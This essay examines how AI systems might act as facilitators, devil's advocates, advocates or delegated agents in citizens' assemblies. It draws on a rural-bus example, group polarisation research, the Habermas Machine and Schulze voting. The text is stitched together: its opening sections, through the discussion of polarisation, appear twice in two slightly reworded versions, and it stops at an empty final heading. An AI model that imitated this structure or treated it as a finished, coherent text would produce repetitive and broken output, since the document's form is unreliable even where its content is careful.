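# AI as Advocate or Facilitator in Citizens' Assemblies and Deliberative Forums

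## Citizens' assemblies and the roles an AI can play in them

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, picked by lottery to resemble the wider population, who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and make recommendations to a public authority. It is one kind of deliberative forum, which is any organised setting where people exchange reasons on a public question before judging it. Governments now use such forums fairly often. *Innovative citizen participation*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, counts 733 cases from 34 countries between 1979 and 2023. In Germany alone, 58 assemblies began or finished in 2025, according to *2025 review* (2026).

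Researchers have started to use AI systems in these forums, mostly large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. Some serve the whole group as AI facilitators, which manage the discussion, summarise it or draft statements that participants might agree on. An AI advocate argues for a particular group of people, its constituency, who may or may not be in the room.

### How an assembly runs

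Suppose a county has to cut a third of its spending on rural buses, and its council decides to put the problem to an assembly. As the commissioner, the council sets the question, pays the bills and should publicly promise to respond to the recommendations. It should not run the assembly itself. *Before the Assembly*, a guide from DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, assigns that work to an organiser at arm's length from the authority. The organiser recruits the members, supplies the facilitators and prepares the final report.

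The organiser sends invitations to a random sample of between 2,000 and 30,000 people. A second lottery among those who accept selects a group that matches the population on gender, age, place and some measure of social class. Local assemblies typically have 25 to 40 members, and national ones can have well over 100. The guide advises against adding many more criteria, because each one makes the group harder to assemble, so the county's lottery doesn't consider who drives, and 34 of the 40 members do.

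In its guide, DemocracyNext warns organisers who notice this against inviting a few more non-drivers directly. People invited that way could feel that they were there only to represent an interest, while everyone else had come as a member of the community. DemocracyNext prefers to send extra invitations to the places where under-represented people live and still choose participants by lottery.

The assembly begins with a learning phase. A group of experts and stakeholders prepares a reading pack and a list of witnesses, who in this case might include a transport planner, the bus company and a charity for blind people. An advisory group checks both for balance. In the Electoral Reform Society's *What is a Citizens Assembly* (2019), a briefing from a British campaign group, the advisers include campaigners from both sides, who vet the information before the members see it. Witnesses may argue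 for a cause, and each gets equal time. Members then question them. In some assemblies, members also choose some of the witnesses from a prepared list, as Citizen Network's *How to Create a Citizen Assembly* describes.

The members then talk, mostly at small tables with a mix of views at each. A facilitator makes sure everyone is heard but may not discuss the issue itself, a rule the Electoral Reform Society states without exceptions.

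The members then draft recommendations, take them back to smaller groups, revise them several times and vote. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* sets the threshold for each recommendation at 75 to 80 per cent support and gives members the final say over the wording. All this takes at least four full days. National assemblies run longer. The Irish one that considered abortion, among other subjects, met over twelve weekends, according to Carnegie UK's *Citizens' Assembly of Ireland*.

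The 80 per cent threshold does not protect the minority who need the bus. A recommendation needs 32 of the assembly's 40 votes, and there are 34 drivers, so they can pass one without persuading a single non-driver. The non-drivers' case therefore has to be taken into account during the discussion if it is to count.

### Four jobs for an AI at the same table

Suppose it is the third day. All eight people at one table happen to drive, and most of them have come to like a plan to replace the fixed routes with minibuses that passengers book through a phone app. One member, whose mother has given up driving, is uneasy. The organiser could add an AI to this table in any of four roles.

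A **facilitator** serves all eight members, and the organiser instructs it. It listens, then reports where the members agree and where they don't. The best-known system of this kind, the Habermas Machine, drafts statements that a whole group might endorse. The facilitator that Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) built in *Consensus or Diversity?* also suggests a compromise or a next step. The instructions for a neutral AI can be strict. Those in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) forbid it to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise a participant's stance, or make up counterarguments simply to challenge someone.

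A facilitator can follow all of those rules and still do its job badly. For example, it might write that the table "supports bookable minibuses, with attention to accessibility" when the uneasy member had said that her mother does not own a smartphone and would be stuck at home. The facilitator has not taken a side, but it has reduced her objection to the word "accessibility".

The organiser can tell the AI to act as a **devil's advocate** and argue against whichever option the table currently favours. If the table prefers the minibuses on Saturday morning, the AI asks what happens in a valley with no phone signal. If the table decides after lunch to keep the fixed routes, the AI asks why the county should pay for buses that run nearly empty. Its objections are meant to help the group judge its options, and nobody in the county needs to hold them. The role fails if the objections are so weak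 that members wrongly believe they have tested their plan. It also fails if the AI keeps attacking one option whatever the table thinks, because it has then become an advocate without telling anyone. The role is also difficult to apply to politics because, as Xia and colleagues point out, earlier AI devil's advocates typically worked on decisions that were supposed to have a correct answer, and a choice between bus services has none.

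**An advocate for non-drivers** argues for the interests of that group throughout. If the table decides to keep the fixed routes, a devil's advocate would argue against the decision, but this AI may have no reason to. Its arguments depend on its brief, meaning the instructions, data and sources it is given. The organiser, a disability charity or a panel of non-drivers could write the brief, as could, less desirably, the company that hopes to sell the county its booking app. The AI would sound much the same to members at the table, and just as fluent, whoever wrote it.

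An AI advocate for non-drivers can represent them badly in several ways. It might describe them all as pensioners and leave out the seventeen-year-old who wants a late bus on Fridays. It might also convey what non-drivers want but not what they would give up, such as whether they would trade the Sunday service for the school bus. Participants who have to cut a budget need that information, and *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) challenges the assumption that a language model playing a type of person weighs such trade-offs as a real holder of the view would. Poor advocacy can also leave a constituency worse off than if no one had spoken for it. *The Empty Chair* (2025), which tested AI characters that voice missing perspectives, warns that weak or badly framed contributions could lead participants to think less of the views in question.

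An AI can act as **a delegated agent for one absent resident**. Suppose Dilys, a care worker on night shifts, turned down her invitation because she could not spare the days. An AI interviews her about buses and then takes part in her place, serving her and following her instructions. She may well drive, and her agent may well argue for deeper cuts. Such systems exist. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where users can edit or withdraw what their agents have said. The agent does its job badly if it presents as hers an opinion that a language model would have given anyway. An assembly that admitted the agent would also have to decide whether it could vote, and explain why Dilys should get a stand-in when thousands of people who never received an invitation do not.

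Real systems do not always keep to one role. The program in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) monitors a chatroom and adds arguments that nobody has made, without speaking for anyone in particular. Alongside their facilitator, Xia and colleagues built a second system that identifies which type of citizen is missing from the conversation and argues from that person's point of view. The type of citizen it represents can change from one round to the next. An organiser can usefully ask of any such system whether its position depends on what the participants think, and whether the people it speaks for can correct it.

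### Why a balanced discussion can still go wrong

The main argument for adding an advocate or a devil's advocate comes from research on group polarisation, the tendency of a like-minded group to move further in its initial direction after discussion. The term refers to a shift within one group, not to two groups moving apart. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) gathers the evidence. For example, people who mildly favour gun control favour it more strongly after talking to each other, and people who mildly oppose it would be expected to oppose it more strongly.

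The effect first appeared in laboratory experiments on risk. The psychologist James Stoner asked management graduate students to judge a series of dilemmas, first alone and then as a group that had to agree. In one, a man with a secure job for life considers joining a new company, and the students had to say how likely the company's success must be before he should move. In 12 of 13 groups, the joint answers were riskier than the members' own first answers. Private opinions also shifted, with 39 per cent becoming riskier, 16 per cent becoming more cautious and the rest staying the same. Other dilemmas, such as whether to marry, later produced shifts towards caution. The direction of the shift depended on which way the group leaned at the start.

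Sunstein gives two explanations. The first is that a group's leanings shape the arguments its members hear. A table of people who like the minibuses will think of more reasons for them than against, so each member hears a lopsided set of reasons and moves accordingly. The second is social comparison. People want the group to think well of them, and want to think well of themselves, so they adjust their positions when they learn what the others think. A member who thought of herself as keen on modernising the buses finds that everyone else is keener, and takes a stronger position to keep her place among them. In support of this second explanation, seeing other people's positions without any discussion produced a shift about half as large as discussion did. But as Sunstein concedes, other people's positions are also evidence about what is right, so the finding does not prove this explanation.

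Most experiments cannot separate the effect of social comparison from the effect of arguments, because both predict the same movement in a group that leans one way. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments, with 455 undergraduates, designed to separate them. The researchers formed groups from two camps of similar size on opposite sides of an issue. The gap between the camps should widen if members compare themselves with their own camp, and narrow if they respond to arguments, since each side hears reasons it had lacked. The gap narrowed a great deal, though there was also a comparatively small amount of ordinary polarisation. This is decent evidence for the argument-pool explanation, at least among students in a laboratory.

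Whether assemblies polarise is another matter. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked at 21 Deliberative Polls, a related kind of forum in which a random sample of people read balanced briefing papers, talk in lightly moderated small groups, question experts and fill in a questionnaire before and after. They put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured polarisation as

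(group average after − group average before) × side,

where "side" is +1 if the group started above the midpoint and −1 if it started below. A table that moved from 0.6 to 0.7 in favour of minibuses would score +0.1, and so would a table that moved from 0.4 to 0.3. Across 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue, only 45.4 per cent polarised. The average score was −0.022, a very slight movement back towards the middle.

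The law of group polarisation has exceptions, and well-run forums seem to be among them. Kim (2026), in *The law of group polarization revisited*, found much the same in transcripts of an online deliberation among young American adults, where fewer than half of 453 pairings polarised. The make-up of a group also did not predict whether its arguments were lopsided, which weakens the case for adding an advocate. Eight drivers with a good reading pack, for example, might raise the non-drivers' case unprompted.

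I would not take this as far as saying that the bus table is safe.

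## Citizens' assemblies and the roles an AI can play in them

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, picked by lottery to resemble the wider population, who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and make recommendations to a public authority. It is one kind of deliberative forum, which is any organised setting where people exchange reasons on a public question before judging it. Governments now use such forums fairly often. The OECD's *Innovative citizen participation* counts 733 cases from 34 countries between 1979 and 2023. In Germany alone, 58 assemblies began or finished in 2025, according to *2025 review* (2026).

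Researchers have started to use AI systems in these forums, mostly large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. Some are AI facilitators, which serve the whole group by managing the discussion, summarising it or drafting statements of common ground. An AI advocate instead argues for a particular set of people, its constituency, who may or may not be present.

### How an assembly runs

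In an invented example, a county has to cut a third of its spending on rural buses, and its council decides to put the problem to an assembly. As the commissioner, the council sets the question, pays the bills and should publicly promise to respond to the recommendations. It should not run the assembly itself. *Before the Assembly*, a guide by DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, gives that work to an organiser at arm's length from the authority. The organiser recruits the members, supplies the facilitators and prepares the final report.

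The organiser invites a random sample of 2,000 to 30,000 people. A second lottery, among those who accept, selects a group that matches the population on gender, age, place and some measure of social class. Local assemblies typically have 25 to 40 members, and national ones can have well over 100. The guide advises against adding many more criteria because they make the group harder to put together. The county's lottery therefore takes no account of who drives, and 34 of the assembly's 40 members do.

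DemocracyNext warns organisers who notice this against inviting a few more non-drivers directly. People invited that way could feel that they were there only to represent an interest, while everyone else had come as a member of the community. DemocracyNext prefers to send extra invitations to the places where under-represented people live and still choose members by lottery.

The assembly begins with a learning phase. A group of experts and stakeholders prepares a reading pack and a list of witnesses, who in this case might include a transport planner, the bus company and a charity for blind people. An advisory group checks that both are balanced. In *What is a Citizens Assembly* (2019), a briefing by the Electoral Reform Society, a British campaign group, the advisers include campaigners from both sides, who vet the information before the members see it. Witnesses may argue for a cause,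 and each gets equal time. Members then question them. In some assemblies, members also choose some of the witnesses from a prepared list, as Citizen Network's *How to Create a Citizen Assembly* describes.

After that the members talk, mostly at small tables that each have a mix of views. A facilitator makes sure everyone is heard but may not discuss the issue itself. The Electoral Reform Society states this last rule without exceptions.

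The members then draft recommendations, take them back to smaller groups, revise them several times and vote. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* sets the threshold for each recommendation at 75 to 80 per cent support and gives members the final say over the wording. All this takes at least four full days. National assemblies run longer. The Irish assembly that considered abortion, among other subjects, met over twelve weekends, according to Carnegie UK's *Citizens' Assembly of Ireland*.

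In the bus assembly, the 80 per cent threshold does little to protect the minority who need the bus. A recommendation needs 32 of the 40 votes, and 34 members are drivers, so the drivers can pass anything they agree on without persuading a single non-driver. If the non-drivers' case is to affect the result, it has to do so during the discussion.

### Four jobs for an AI at the same table

Suppose it is the third day. Everyone at one table of eight happens to drive, and most of them have warmed to a plan to replace the fixed routes with minibuses that passengers book through a phone app. One member, whose mother has given up driving, is uneasy. The organiser could bring in an AI to do any of four jobs.

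A facilitator would serve all eight members, on the organiser's instructions. It follows the discussion and reports where the members agree and disagree. The best-known system of this kind, the Habermas Machine, drafts statements that a whole group might endorse. The facilitator built in *Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also suggests a compromise or a next step. The instructions for a neutral AI can be strict. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) forbids its AI to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise a participant's stance, or make up counterarguments simply to challenge someone.

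A facilitator can do its job badly without breaking any of those rules. Suppose the uneasy member says that her mother does not own a smartphone and would be stuck at home, and the AI then writes in its summary that the table "supports bookable minibuses, with attention to accessibility". Only the word "accessibility" remains of her objection, yet nobody at the table could point to the moment when the AI took a side.

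The organiser could instead tell the AI to play devil's advocate by finding the table's leading view and attacking it. In the morning, when the table favours the minibuses, the AI asks what happens in a valley with no phone signal. If the table decides after lunch to keep the fixed routes, the AI has to ask why the county should pay for buses that run nearly empty. Its objections are meant to help the group judge its options, and nobody in the county needs to hold them. The role fails if the objections are so weak that members wrongly think they have tested their plan. It also fails if the AI keeps attacking one option whatever the table thinks, because it is then acting as an advocate without telling anyone. The role is also harder to use in politics. Xia and colleagues point out that earlier AI devil's advocates typically worked on decisions with a presumed correct answer, and a choice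 between bus services has none.

An AI advocate for non-drivers argues only for that group's interests. If the table decides to keep the fixed routes, the devil's advocate has to argue against the decision, but this AI may have no reason to object. What it argues depends on its brief, meaning the instructions, data and sources behind it. The organiser could write that brief, or a disability charity, a panel of non-drivers or, less desirably, the company that hopes to sell the county its booking app. The members might hear much the same fluent prose whoever wrote it.

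An AI advocate for non-drivers could represent them badly in several ways. It might treat them all as pensioners and leave out the seventeen-year-old who wants a late bus on Fridays. It might describe what non-drivers want but get wrong what they would give up, such as whether they would trade the Sunday service for the school bus. Participants with a budget to cut need to know this, and *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) challenges the assumption that a language model playing a type of person weighs such trade-offs as a real holder of the view would. Poor advocacy can also leave a constituency worse off than having no advocate. *The Empty Chair* (2025), which concerns AI characters that voice missing perspectives, includes a warning that weak or badly framed contributions could lead participants to think less of those views.

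The last role is to stand in for an absent resident. Suppose Dilys, a care worker on night shifts, turned down her invitation because she could not spare the days. An AI acting as her delegated agent interviews her about buses, then takes part in her place, serving her and following her instructions. She may well drive, and her agent may well argue for deeper cuts. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing public platform on which users can edit or withdraw what their agents have said. The agent does its job badly if it presents as hers an opinion that a language model would have produced without interviewing her. An assembly that admitted the agent would also have to decide whether it could vote, and why Dilys should get a stand-in when thousands of people who were never invited do not.

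Real systems do not always keep to one role. The program in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) monitors a chatroom and adds arguments that nobody has made, without speaking for anyone in particular. Alongside their facilitator, Xia and colleagues built a second system that works out which type of citizen is missing from the conversation and argues from that person's point of view. The type it represents can change from one round to the next. An organiser can usefully ask of any such system whether its position depends on what the participants think, and whether the people it speaks for can correct it.

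### Group polarisation and its two causes

Much of the case for adding an advocate or a devil's advocate comes from research on group polarisation, the tendency of a like-minded group to move further in its initial direction after discussion. The term describes a shift within one group, not two camps moving apart. Sunstein (1999) gathered the evidence in *The Law of Group Polarization*. For example, people who lean towards gun control are likely to support it more enthusiastically after talking to each other.

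The effect was first found in laboratory experiments on risk. J.A.F. Stoner, then a master's student at MIT, asked graduate students of management to judge a series of dilemmas, first alone and then as a group that had to agree. In one, they had to say how likely a new company's success must be before someone with a secure job for life should leave to join it. In 12 of 13 groups, the joint answers were riskier than the members' first answers. Private opinions also changed, with 39 per cent shifting towards risk, 16 per cent towards caution, and the rest staying the same. Other dilemmas, such as whether to marry, later produced shifts towards caution. The direction depended on which way the group leaned at the start.

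Sunstein gives two explanations. The first is that the arguments a group hears reflect its members' initial views. A table of people who like the minibuses will think of more reasons for them than against, so each member hears mostly favourable reasons and becomes more favourable. The second is social comparison. People want the group to think well of them and want to think well of themselves, so they adjust their positions when they learn what the others think. A member who saw herself as keen on modernising the buses finds that everyone else is keener, and becomes keener to keep her place in the group. One finding supports this explanation: merely seeing other people's positions, without discussion, produced a shift towards risk about half as large as discussion did. But Sunstein concedes that other people's positions are also evidence about what is right, so the finding does not settle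 whether social comparison caused the shift.

Most experiments cannot separate the effects of social comparison from those of arguments, because both predict the same movement in a group that leans one way. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates that avoid this problem by forming groups from two camps of similar size on opposite sides of an issue. Social comparison should widen the gap between the camps, whereas hearing new arguments from the other side should narrow it. The gap narrowed a great deal, and the ordinary polarisation that also appeared was small by comparison. This is decent evidence for the argument-pool explanation, at least among students in a laboratory.

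Whether assemblies polarise is another matter. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked at 21 Deliberative Polls, a related kind of forum in which a random sample of people read balanced briefing papers, talk in lightly moderated small groups, question experts and fill in a questionnaire before and after. They put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured polarisation as

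(group average after − group average before) × side,

where "side" is +1 if the group started above the midpoint and −1 if it started below. A table that moved from 0.6 to 0.7 in favour of minibuses would score +0.1, and so would a table that moved from 0.4 to 0.3. Across 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue, only 45.4 per cent polarised. The average score was −0.022, a very slight movement back towards the middle.

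So the law of group polarisation has exceptions, and well-run forums seem to be among them. *The law of group polarization revisited* (Kim, 2026) found much the same in transcripts of an online deliberation among young American adults, where fewer than half of 453 pairings polarised. The make-up of a group also did not predict whether its arguments were lopsided, which weakens the case for adding an advocate. Eight drivers with a good reading pack, for example, might raise the non-drivers' case unprompted.

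The bus table could still polarise. Many individual tables did, even though the average was near zero. Participants in a Deliberative Poll also don't have to reach a joint decision, whereas an assembly has to draft and vote, and Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that deciding together may change the effects. But a move towards an extreme can be reasonable, since people who have never thought about buses may start near the middle out of ignorance and reach a firm view once they know something.

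*Beyond Polarization* (2026) coded 6,232 statements from 116 groups in an online deliberative poll. Support voiced in the discussion strongly predicted which way a group's opinions then moved, and the link was stronger when speakers justified their views well. It was no stronger for new arguments, although Sunstein had expected these to be especially persuasive. These are correlations, but they suggest that an AI may not change opinions much merely by saying something new.

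### When an AI takes a side

The two causes of polarisation point to different remedies. If participants polarise because they hear too few arguments, an AI advocate can add the missing ones, while a facilitator that only summarises repeats what they have already said. If they polarise through social comparison, a facilitator could make it worse by telling them that most of the table favours the minibuses. An advocate might not help much either, since people may not compare themselves with a machine.

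Citizens' assemblies already include open partisans. Witnesses argue for their side, and DemocracyNext suggests assigning some members to speak for future generations or the natural world. Unlike a witness, who speaks in an allotted slot and then leaves, an AI advocate could answer every point at every table for as long as the assembly lasts.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that AI should lower the barriers to taking part without substituting machine judgement for human choice. Its principles include equality, inclusiveness and supporting active citizenship rather than replacing it. An AI advocate for non-drivers would bring these principles into conflict. It would serve inclusiveness by representing people whom the lottery largely missed, but it would work against equality by giving them a tireless speaker that shopkeepers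 and taxpayers lack. It may also weaken active citizenship if the organiser is tempted to stop looking for actual non-drivers.

An AI that openly takes a side in a forum, instead of serving everyone, may raise arguments that the table would have missed, and members who know its bias can discount it. But members may lose confidence that the AI works for all of them, and whoever writes its brief gains a say in the discussion without being chosen by lottery. The case for an advocate also depends on how good the alternative is. A facilitator that had reported the smartphone objection accurately might have done as much for non-drivers as an advocate would, with fewer drawbacks.

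## How an AI facilitator works and where its neutrality ends

Whether a facilitator reports the smartphone objection accurately depends on how it turns several people's opinions into one text. The Habermas Machine is a good system to examine because its makers, most of them at Google DeepMind, published both the procedure and the tests. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) calls it a "caucus mediator", which deals with each party in private and then proposes something they might all accept. Group members exchange written messages with the machine and never talk to each other.

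### The Habermas Machine, step by step

Suppose five members of the bus assembly, the uneasy one among them, use the machine to discuss whether minibuses should replace the fixed routes.

1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it. In the experiments people had five minutes and wrote 65 words on average.
2. A language model reads all five paragraphs and drafts a batch of candidate group statements, perhaps 32 of them.
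3. A second language model, the personalised reward model, predicts how much each member would agree with each candidate, going by what that member wrote. This gives every member a predicted ranking of statements that he or she has not yet seen.
4. A voting rule combines the five predicted rankings. The statements that do best go to the members, who rank them for real, and the same rule picks the winner.
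5. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The woman whose mother has no smartphone can complain here that "accessibility" does not cover it.
6. The machine drafts again from the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques, and steps 3 and 4 repeat. Members then say whether they prefer the revised statement or the first one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests that removed parts of the system, the predicted vote in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed.

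### How the Schulze method picks a statement

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, sets out in full. It compares the statements two at a time. Say the machine has drafted three:

- A: replace all the fixed routes with minibuses.
- B: keep all the fixed routes.
- C: keep the fixed routes on the main roads and run minibuses elsewhere.

| Number of members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
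|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | A | B |

Three of the five members prefer C to A, and three prefer C to B, so C beats both and wins, although only one member put it first. A simple count of first choices would have placed C last. The rule suits a search for common ground because it can find a statement that most people prefer to each alternative, even when it is hardly anyone's favourite.

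Sometimes no statement beats all the others. With seven members, suppose three rank the statements A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3, so the preferences go round in a circle. The Schulze method handles this by counting indirect wins as well as direct ones. A chain of wins is only as strong as its weakest link:

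- from A to C, by way of B: min(5, 5) = 5
- from C to A, directly: 4

A's chain is stronger, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because A's direct win has strength 5 and B's chain back to A through C has strength min(5, 4) = 4. A therefore wins, and the method has in effect ignored the closest of the three results.

The Schulze method also keeps similar drafts from splitting their supporters' votes, as they would under a count of first choices. This matters when a language model writes the candidates, because many of the 32 drafts will be near-copies of each other. But no voting rule can choose a statement that the model never drafted. If none of the 32 mentions smartphones, the objection is excluded before anyone votes.

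### What the 2024 experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The machine ran on Chinchilla, a language model already dated at the time, so the results don't measure what AI can do now.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and picking one person in each at random to mediate. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Members chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The lead is modest, and the human mediators were amateurs who had no round of critiques to learn from, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with a professional facilitator. Another 155 people, who had not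 taken part in the discussions, judged the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

By one measure, the critiques gave minorities more influence. The researchers placed each opinion and group statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree" and estimated how strongly each side had influenced the statement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share, and 0.36 in the revised ones. It seems that the first draft leans towards the majority and the revision moves somewhat towards the minority in response to its objections.

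The members themselves moved the other way, with the majority camp growing in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority camp in only 20 to 26 per cent. Group polarisation would push in the same direction. Opinions in the Deliberative Polls that Luskin and colleagues studied drifted very slightly towards the middle, though the measures differ. A non-driver could therefore get better wording into the statement and still end up with fewer people on their side.

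Groups also became less divided. The larger side's lead over the smaller grew by about eight percentage points, while groups that only read each other's opinions did not change. The procedure, rather than the AI, may explain some of this effect, because views converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

The last test was a "virtual citizens' assembly" of 200 people, selected to match the UK population, who met online for three one-hour sessions in 2023. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and opinion on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But this assembly had no witnesses and no learning phase, so it resembled a real one mainly in its membership. The machine also cannot check facts, so if all five members of a group believe that the county's buses run empty,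 it may repeat this in its statement.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues conclude that AI mediation is promising but needs much more work before it can support real decisions. Its main attraction is scale. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and AI could find common ground at each table, then across clusters of ten tables, then across all the clusters. Residents could read the statement at every level and see where their point had disappeared. Nobody has shown that this works, and Tessler and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements. They also worry that members might misstate their opinions to sway the result, and they don't settle who should train and run such a system.

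### What public bodies use AI for

Organisers of real forums mostly use AI for simpler tasks. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) finds practitioners experimenting with transcription, translation, summaries and learning materials. With Dembrane, a Dutch product, for example, participants record their small-group conversations on their own phones, and the software transcribes them and identifies themes while everyone is still in the room. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, highlights that participants can then challenge the software's interpretation of what they said. Bridge's *An AI assistant for group discussions* (2026) reports that Dembrane removed the need for note-taking at a deliberation workshop in Ukraine and gave more nuanced results the more often the group returned to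 it. These are users' impressions, with no comparison group.

Governments also use AI to sort written comments. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) cites Engaged California, a state programme that began with rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, and Fort Collins, Colorado, which used AI to process more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute.

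AI that manages live conversation has a longer record. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Citizens' Assemblies* (McKinney, 2024) describes the automated facilitator on Stanford University's online platform, which allocates speaking time and detects abuse and stalled conversations. In one project it facilitated 2,069 small groups, which would otherwise have needed more than 500 human moderators working in 19 languages.

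Tests closer to an assembly are small or recent. *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026) compares two forums run in Kirklees, in the north of England, in April 2026. One had 15 residents and an AI assistant with local knowledge, and the other had 14 residents and no assistant. With only one group of each kind, any difference between them could come from who happened to attend. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens’ Assembly* (Blank, 2026) examines how members of an actual assembly use a chatbot and how it affects their deliberation.

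The evidence is firmer for an AI that drafts nothing. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some first talked through their own views with a chatbot that avoided steering them. Their group discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard index of deliberative quality than discussions without prior reflection, and 0.27 higher than discussions after people had reflected alone. The gain was largest in groups that disagreed. So a facilitator can improve a discussion without deciding what the group has in common, the step where most problems with neutrality start.

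### Choices that favour someone

A summary has to leave things out. Weinberg gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A tool designed for overall accuracy may group the 200 under "community impact" or drop them, and its summary would still be accurate about 98 per cent of the comments. Those who lose out are nearly always people with unusual concerns. Chwalisz and colleagues report that practitioners describe AI summaries as a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work.

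An AI that invites quiet members to speak helps a shy objector, but if the quiet members are simply content with the proposal, the same rule produces more speeches in favour. A rigid limit on speaking time most disadvantages people who are upset or who need to tell a personal story to make their point. Human facilitators adjust for such things, and McKinney doubts that AI can do so as well.

An AI facilitator also has to decide what counts as common ground. It could write, "We support bookable minibuses," or "We agree that the present service costs too much, and we disagree about whether people without smartphones could use the new one." Both statements might be true of the same group, but the first helps members who want to settle the matter that afternoon, while the second keeps the objection about smartphones on the agenda.

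Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine's design treats agreement as the necessary end of a discussion and leaves no room for finding that two sides cannot be reconciled. He adds that the designers filtered the questions, and that wording can bias them. One sample question asked whether to "further increase" corporation tax, which suggests that it had already gone up a lot.

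Some of this criticism goes too far. As he acknowledges, the questions are not strictly part of the machine, and an organiser could supply others. Tessler and colleagues also say in the 2026 paper that a group statement may record a disagreement. But the developers trained the machine on what participants endorsed, so it tends to favour wording that nobody minds. Eight people can endorse "with attention to accessibility", for example, while meaning different things by it.

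### Equal speakers and equal views

People who call a facilitator neutral may mean that it treats all speakers equally or all views equally. At most tables it cannot do both. Suppose the eight members of the bus table have 40 minutes, and seven of them favour the minibuses. If each member speaks for five minutes, the table hears 35 minutes in favour and five against. If each side gets 20 minutes, the one objector has 20 and the other seven have less than three each. The seven could fairly complain that the AI has penalised them for agreeing.

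The figures from the 2024 experiments fit this distinction. On the researchers' scale, equal treatment of speakers would give the average minority a weight of 0.29, and equal treatment of two views would give it 0.50. The revised statements gave it 0.36, a third of the way between them. That weight resulted from who wrote critiques and how the model responded to them, and nobody chose it as the fair one. A designer could choose deliberately, for example by changing the voting rule, which Tessler and colleagues point out could amplify minority voices. But that choice would be political, and an assembly might reasonably want to make it itself rather than leave it to the organiser or the vendor.

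Even treating speakers equally is difficult, because the personalised reward model has to predict everyone's preferences equally well, and language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. If the model wrongly predicts a member's preferences from their paragraph, that member's vote in the predicted election goes to the wrong statement.

### A view that nobody at the table holds

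A facilitator that treated all views equally would still be limited to the views that members express. Suppose a seventeen-year-old outside the assembly wants a late bus on Fridays, and no member mentions it. The Habermas Machine has no written opinion from her, so it doesn't predict how she would rank the drafts. A draft that proposed the bus would gain support only if the members present happened to care about it.

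The organiser could tell the facilitator to raise the missing view. The AI would then have to choose the teenager over everyone else the table has forgotten, such as shopkeepers, bus drivers and tourists. It would also have to decide how strongly to put her case and how to reply when someone says that the late bus would run empty. The members' discussion doesn't settle these questions, so someone else has to, and that person is in effect writing an advocate's brief. The AI then becomes an advocate for teenagers, even if the organiser still calls it a facilitator. A member who has just argued with it about the late bus also has less reason to trust its summary of the argument. Xia and colleagues used separate systems for facilitation and advocacy in their comparison.

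A facilitator can address missing views in some ways without changing its role. It can ask who would find the new service harder to use and leave the answer to the members. It can also mention that they have not discussed a page of the reading pack, which the advisory group has already checked for balance. Chwalisz and colleagues approve of AI drawing attention to perspectives a group has passed over, as long as people still do the deliberating.

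In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues go further and imagine a mediator that proposes plans no member has suggested. This can still count as facilitation if the AI looks for a plan the members would accept and drops it when they reject it. An advocate for the teenager should not drop her request for a late bus merely because eight drivers dislike it. Kelly McBride, a practitioner whom McKinney interviewed, asked of AI-written consensus statements, "at what point does the AI become a participant?" A workable answer is that the AI becomes a participant when it holds on to a position that no member has given it.

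### Why imperfect neutrality is still worth having

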